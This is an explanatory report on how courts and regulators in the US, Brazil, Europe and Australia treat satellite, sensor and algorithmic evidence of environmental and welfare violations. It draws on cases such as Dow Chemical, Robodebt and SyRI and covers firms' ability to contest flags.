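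### Aerial photographs of a chemical plant

Before a court considers what an image proves, it may have to decide whether the regulator was allowed to take it. The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow ran a 2,000-acre plant with tight security on the ground. When it refused EPA an on-site inspection, the agency hired a commercial photographer instead of seeking a warrant. The photographer took pictures from lawful airspace with a standard mapping camera. Dow sued, arguing that EPA had exceeded its powers and that the photography was a search requiring a warrant under the Fourth Amendment.

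All nine justices agreed that EPA could use aerial photography. Congress had given the agency power to investigate, and the agency needed no explicit permission for methods of observation that the public could also use. The justices split five to four on the constitutional question. The majority considered the open areas of an industrial site more like an open field, where nobody can legitimately demand privacy, than the grounds of a home.

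The majority also stressed that EPA had used a conventional camera, not "some unique sensory device not available to the public", and that the pictures revealed no intimate details. Planet Labs sells its images to anyone, so they probably fit this reasoning. It is less clear whether a spectrometer that reveals an invisible gas does. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the court held that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager that the public does not generally use. But Kyllo concerned a home, and Carbon Mapper publishes its methane detections. Farms may raise more legal difficulty than gas fields, because the family's house often stands beside the barns.

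### Evidence other than the official test

US air-pollution rules usually name an official test for each emission limit, and some polluters argued that nothing else could prove a violation. One federal court agreed, and Congress overruled it in 1990. According to EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997), plants typically did these tests once every five years, at a cost of up to $100,000. They usually scheduled and ran the tests themselves, so they could tune their equipment beforehand.

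The 1997 rule lets EPA, states and citizens use any credible evidence to prove a violation, and lets a firm use it to disprove one. The evidence has to bear on whether the plant would have passed the official test had it been performed at the time. A plume image gives an emission rate in kilograms an hour, so if the limit is a concentration in the stack, an expert has to show how the two relate. EPA had proposed a list of monitoring methods that courts should presume credible, but dropped it and left judges to decide case by case.

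Courts have not always accepted better data as proof. Chapman's *Elements of Enforceable Permit* describes a decision, apparently from 2014, under West Virginia's rules, in which the court refused to accept readings from monitors that continuously measure how opaque a plant's smoke is. The official method was for an observer to look at the smoke under prescribed conditions. The court reasoned that because the monitors produce a reading every ten seconds, all year round, using them would in effect make the limit stricter. EPA had rejected that argument in 1997, on the ground that a limit applies continuously unless the rule provides otherwise.

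The court had a point, because a plant that exceeds its limit 0.1 percent of the time would almost never fail an occasional test, but its monitor would record more than 3,000 readings over the limit in a year. But the ruling also protects a plant that pollutes whenever the observer is away. Howard, Guerrero and Ohta argue in *Test Methods Matter* that the official tests can survive the 1997 rule and that courts have limited the rule's reach.

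### Embargoes issued from a desk in Brazil

Brazil's federal environmental agency, IBAMA, penalises landowners directly from satellite images, a practice that has become politically contested. According to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026), officials check newly cleared areas against licence records and, if they find no licence, issue an embargo that bars the owner from using the land for production. Banks can't lend on embargoed land, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may refuse to buy from it. The owner can appeal only after the embargo is issued.

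IBAMA issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, around half of them remotely. A field agent manages two a day at about 50 reais ($10) per hectare, while a desk agent can issue up to ten a day at 3.54 reais per hectare. About 90 percent of clearing in the Amazon is illegal, so an embargo based only on evidence of clearing would be correct about nine times in ten. The licence check should remove most of the remaining errors if the records are complete.

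In May 2025, after IBAMA had embargoed 544 properties in the municipality of Altamira, politicians and agribusiness leaders travelled to the capital to protest. A later bill would make IBAMA notify owners and let them present a defence before an embargo takes effect. The lower house passed it in May 2026. Supporters there complained that owners had no right of defence, and environmentalists replied that remote sensing detects more than 90 percent of deforestation, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). In August 2026 the bill was with a Senate committee, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei nº 2564/2025* (2026).

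It is reasonable to demand a hearing before a sanction that is hard to undo, but a hearing before an embargo would give someone who is still clearing forest more time to finish. Offenders usually pay less than 5 percent of the value of their fines, according to the association that represents IBAMA's agents, so the embargo provides most of the deterrence. A faster appeal after the embargo would address the owners' complaint with less harm to the forest.

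A second bill would require officials to give small farms up to 24 months before imposing an embargo or similar measure. The Climate Observatory, a network of campaign groups, objects that a "small" property can cover about 400 hectares in parts of Amazonas state (Gonçalves, 2026, *Urgência de PL que flexibiliza sanções ambientais acende alerta*).

Brazil has also shifted the burden of proof in farm lending. Since 1 April 2026, banks have had to check whether anyone cleared native vegetation on larger properties after 31 July 2019, according to the environment ministry (MMA, 2026). The rule will cover smaller farms from January 2027. The data come from Prodes, the space agency INPE's deforestation map. A flagged farmer can respond with a permit, a restoration plan or a technical report, according to Boston 25 News.

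Datagro reports that the farmers' confederation, CNA, asked the Supreme Court on 15 April to suspend the rule, arguing that Prodes does not automatically distinguish legal clearing from illegal. In a technical note, CNA (2026) adds that only an embargo can lawfully restrict credit, and that the state has validated just 7.2 percent of the land registrations meant to show a farm's compliance. If that is right, some compliant farmers may struggle to prove it because officials have not validated their registrations.

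INPE defended its data in *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026). A university laboratory outside the agency checked 1,495 sample points in the Amazon and found the Prodes map 98.8 percent accurate. Anyone can request a correction. By 2024, users had contested 683 of the 6.5 million clearings on the map, and INPE had removed 17 of those 683.

Those figures are impressive, but they don't address CNA's objection, because even a perfect map of clearing would not show whether the clearing was licensed. The small number of complaints also dates from before the credit rule, when a flag had milder consequences for a farmer. INPE changed the date of 43 percent of the contested clearings. Under a rule with a cut-off date, a farmer can lose a loan because of a wrong date alone.

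### Images that software has read

European courts decide case by case whether to accept satellite images, according to *From Pixels to Policy to the Court* (Acquarone, Satyanath and colleagues, 2025). No guidance sets a minimum quality for the images, and judges often need expert witnesses, which favours the side that can pay for better ones. A German court ruled in 1996 that satellite images count as visual evidence rather than documents. In 2005 a court in Minden rejected satellite images as too inaccurate to show the size of certain plots, but in 2021 another German court treated Google Earth images as common knowledge.

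Judges in such cases can at least look at the image. If a classifier interpreted the image, they also have to assess the classifier, and the European Space Agency found no established precedent for that in *Satellite Evidence in the Courtroom* (2026). Rapach, Riccardi and Wheate (2025) warn in *Integrating AI in legal analysis of satellite imagery* that even a modest false-positive rate could make such evidence inadmissible in international criminal courts.

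Their remedy is based on "hot-tubbing", a procedure in which opposing experts jointly set out where they agree and disagree. The researchers run two versions of their model, one steered to avoid false positives and the other to avoid false negatives. Classifications on which both versions agree carry the most weight, and lawyers can concentrate on the rest. This helps a court see which classifications are uncertain, but it doesn't replace an independent check, because two versions of one model can make the same mistake, as both detectors did with the dark roof.

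### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-known case of an agency treating a mismatch in its data as proof. It looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person gave no explanation, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

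Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and drew benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treated the person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and calculated a debt that the person did not owe. Officials had previously used such mismatches as a reason to make enquiries. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

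In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's agreement, because averaged income could not prove that the debt existed. By the time Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt used no machine learning. Its income averaging was a tolerable way to choose whom to question, but it did not prove what anyone owed. An environmental agency would make the same mistake if it detected one methane plume, multiplied the emission rate by the 8,760 hours in a year and billed the operator for the total.

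Most firms are better placed than benefit recipients to contest an error. They have chosen a regulated business, the law can require them to keep records, and a wrong bill rarely threatens anyone's rent or food. A refinery with its own monitors may know more about a release than the regulator does, so it is fair to ask it for an explanation. A Punjab farmer with two acres, or a small oil producer whose crew reaches the well three weeks after a satellite detects a release, is in a position much closer to that of a benefit recipient.

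### What a firm needs to contest a flag

To answer a flag, a firm needs the image, with its time and coordinates, to compare with its own logs. It needs a description of the method to work out what else might have produced the signal. It also needs the error rate in real use, which can be far worse than the rate on test data, as it was for the UN's methane network. Finally, it needs a person with the authority and time to drop the case, like the Wisconsin staff who discarded most detections before contacting any farmer.

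Regulators have reasons to withhold some of this information. A firm that knows the cut-off can stay just below it, a supplier's contract may restrict copying of the images, and a complainant may fear reprisals. But the date of the next observation and the list of sites due for inspection would help a cheating firm most, and a firm needs neither to contest a past event. Publishing the false-positive rate would hardly help a firm cheat.

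How much a regulator can fairly withhold from a firm depends on how it uses the flag. If the flag only prompts an inspection, the regulator need not disclose the score, because the inspector's findings will be the evidence. If the regulator fines the firm based on the detection itself, it should disclose everything to the firm, including the cut-off.

The District Court of The Hague took a stricter view of secrecy in February 2020, when it struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used in poorer neighbourhoods. SyRI combined records from many agencies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. A flag only marked someone as worth investigating. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might adapt their behaviour if they knew them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held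 that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked.

A company would struggle to make the same argument, because SyRI pooled sensitive personal data about households, whereas a methane satellite records sunlight reflected from a compressor station. But the ruling could matter for a targeting model that uses the personal records of farmers or other sole traders.

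### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy tests, on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing, but not environmental inspection. A model that ranks factories for visits or finds manure on fields would therefore not normally count as high-risk.

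Criminal cases could be an exception. The list includes software that law-enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence or to assess the risk of a person offending. An environmental agency that investigates crimes could count as such an authority. The provisions on predicting offences apply to natural persons, so they do not cover a forecast that a company will break its permit.

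The classification also determines who can demand an explanation, because the Act gives that right to people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. A firm flagged by an ordinary detector has to rely on general administrative law, which usually obliges officials to give reasons. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and the threshold algorithm that counts India's fires would probably not qualify as AI.

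A bill before Brazil's Senate on AI, sensors and drones in environmental protection would require human supervision based on a decision's consequences rather than its field, covering any decision with legal effects, according to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The science and technology committee approved the bill on 4 November. Human supervision would have made a difference in Robodebt only if the supervisor had the time and evidence to review each case.

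### Polluters detected but not penalised

Every extra check that protects a compliant firm also lets some violators go. In the example, three independent checks leave about one compliant site under suspicion but wrongly clear 27 of the 100 violators. The people who live beside those 27 bear the resulting harm. They may also live where a targeting model sends fewer inspectors, and unlike a flagged firm, they have no flag to appeal.

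EPA has recently become more cautious. In December 2025 it withdrew 2021 guidance that had encouraged settlements to include advanced monitoring and independent audits (E&E News, *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?*). The law firm Sidley expects the agency to concentrate on the clearest violations of law (*EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach*, 2025). That focus should spare firms some doubtful accusations. But the agency and the neighbours rely on monitoring after a settlement to find out whether the pollution has stopped. Starfield, a former official who signed the 2021 guidance, told E&E News that bringing violators into compliance is not enough.

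A detection can also lead to a penalty that changes little. In November 2025 a Brazilian company was fined 268,000 reais for allegedly burning and clearing 134 hectares in Maranhão state, and IBAMA embargoed the area. A state bank's 5.8 million real loan for the farm stayed active, according to Repórter Brasil's *Amid ‘Super El Niño’, Brazilian state bank maintains rural credit for farm*. The borrower, a cattle rancher who is also a judge, calls the embargo "completely illegal". A prompt ruling on the embargo would benefit either the borrower or the neighbours, depending on whether that claim is true.

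Americans who live near a polluter can sue it under the Clean Air Act, and the 1997 rule lets them use the same kinds of evidence as EPA. But if their court follows the West Virginia decision, they can use only the official test, which the plant may schedule and run itself.
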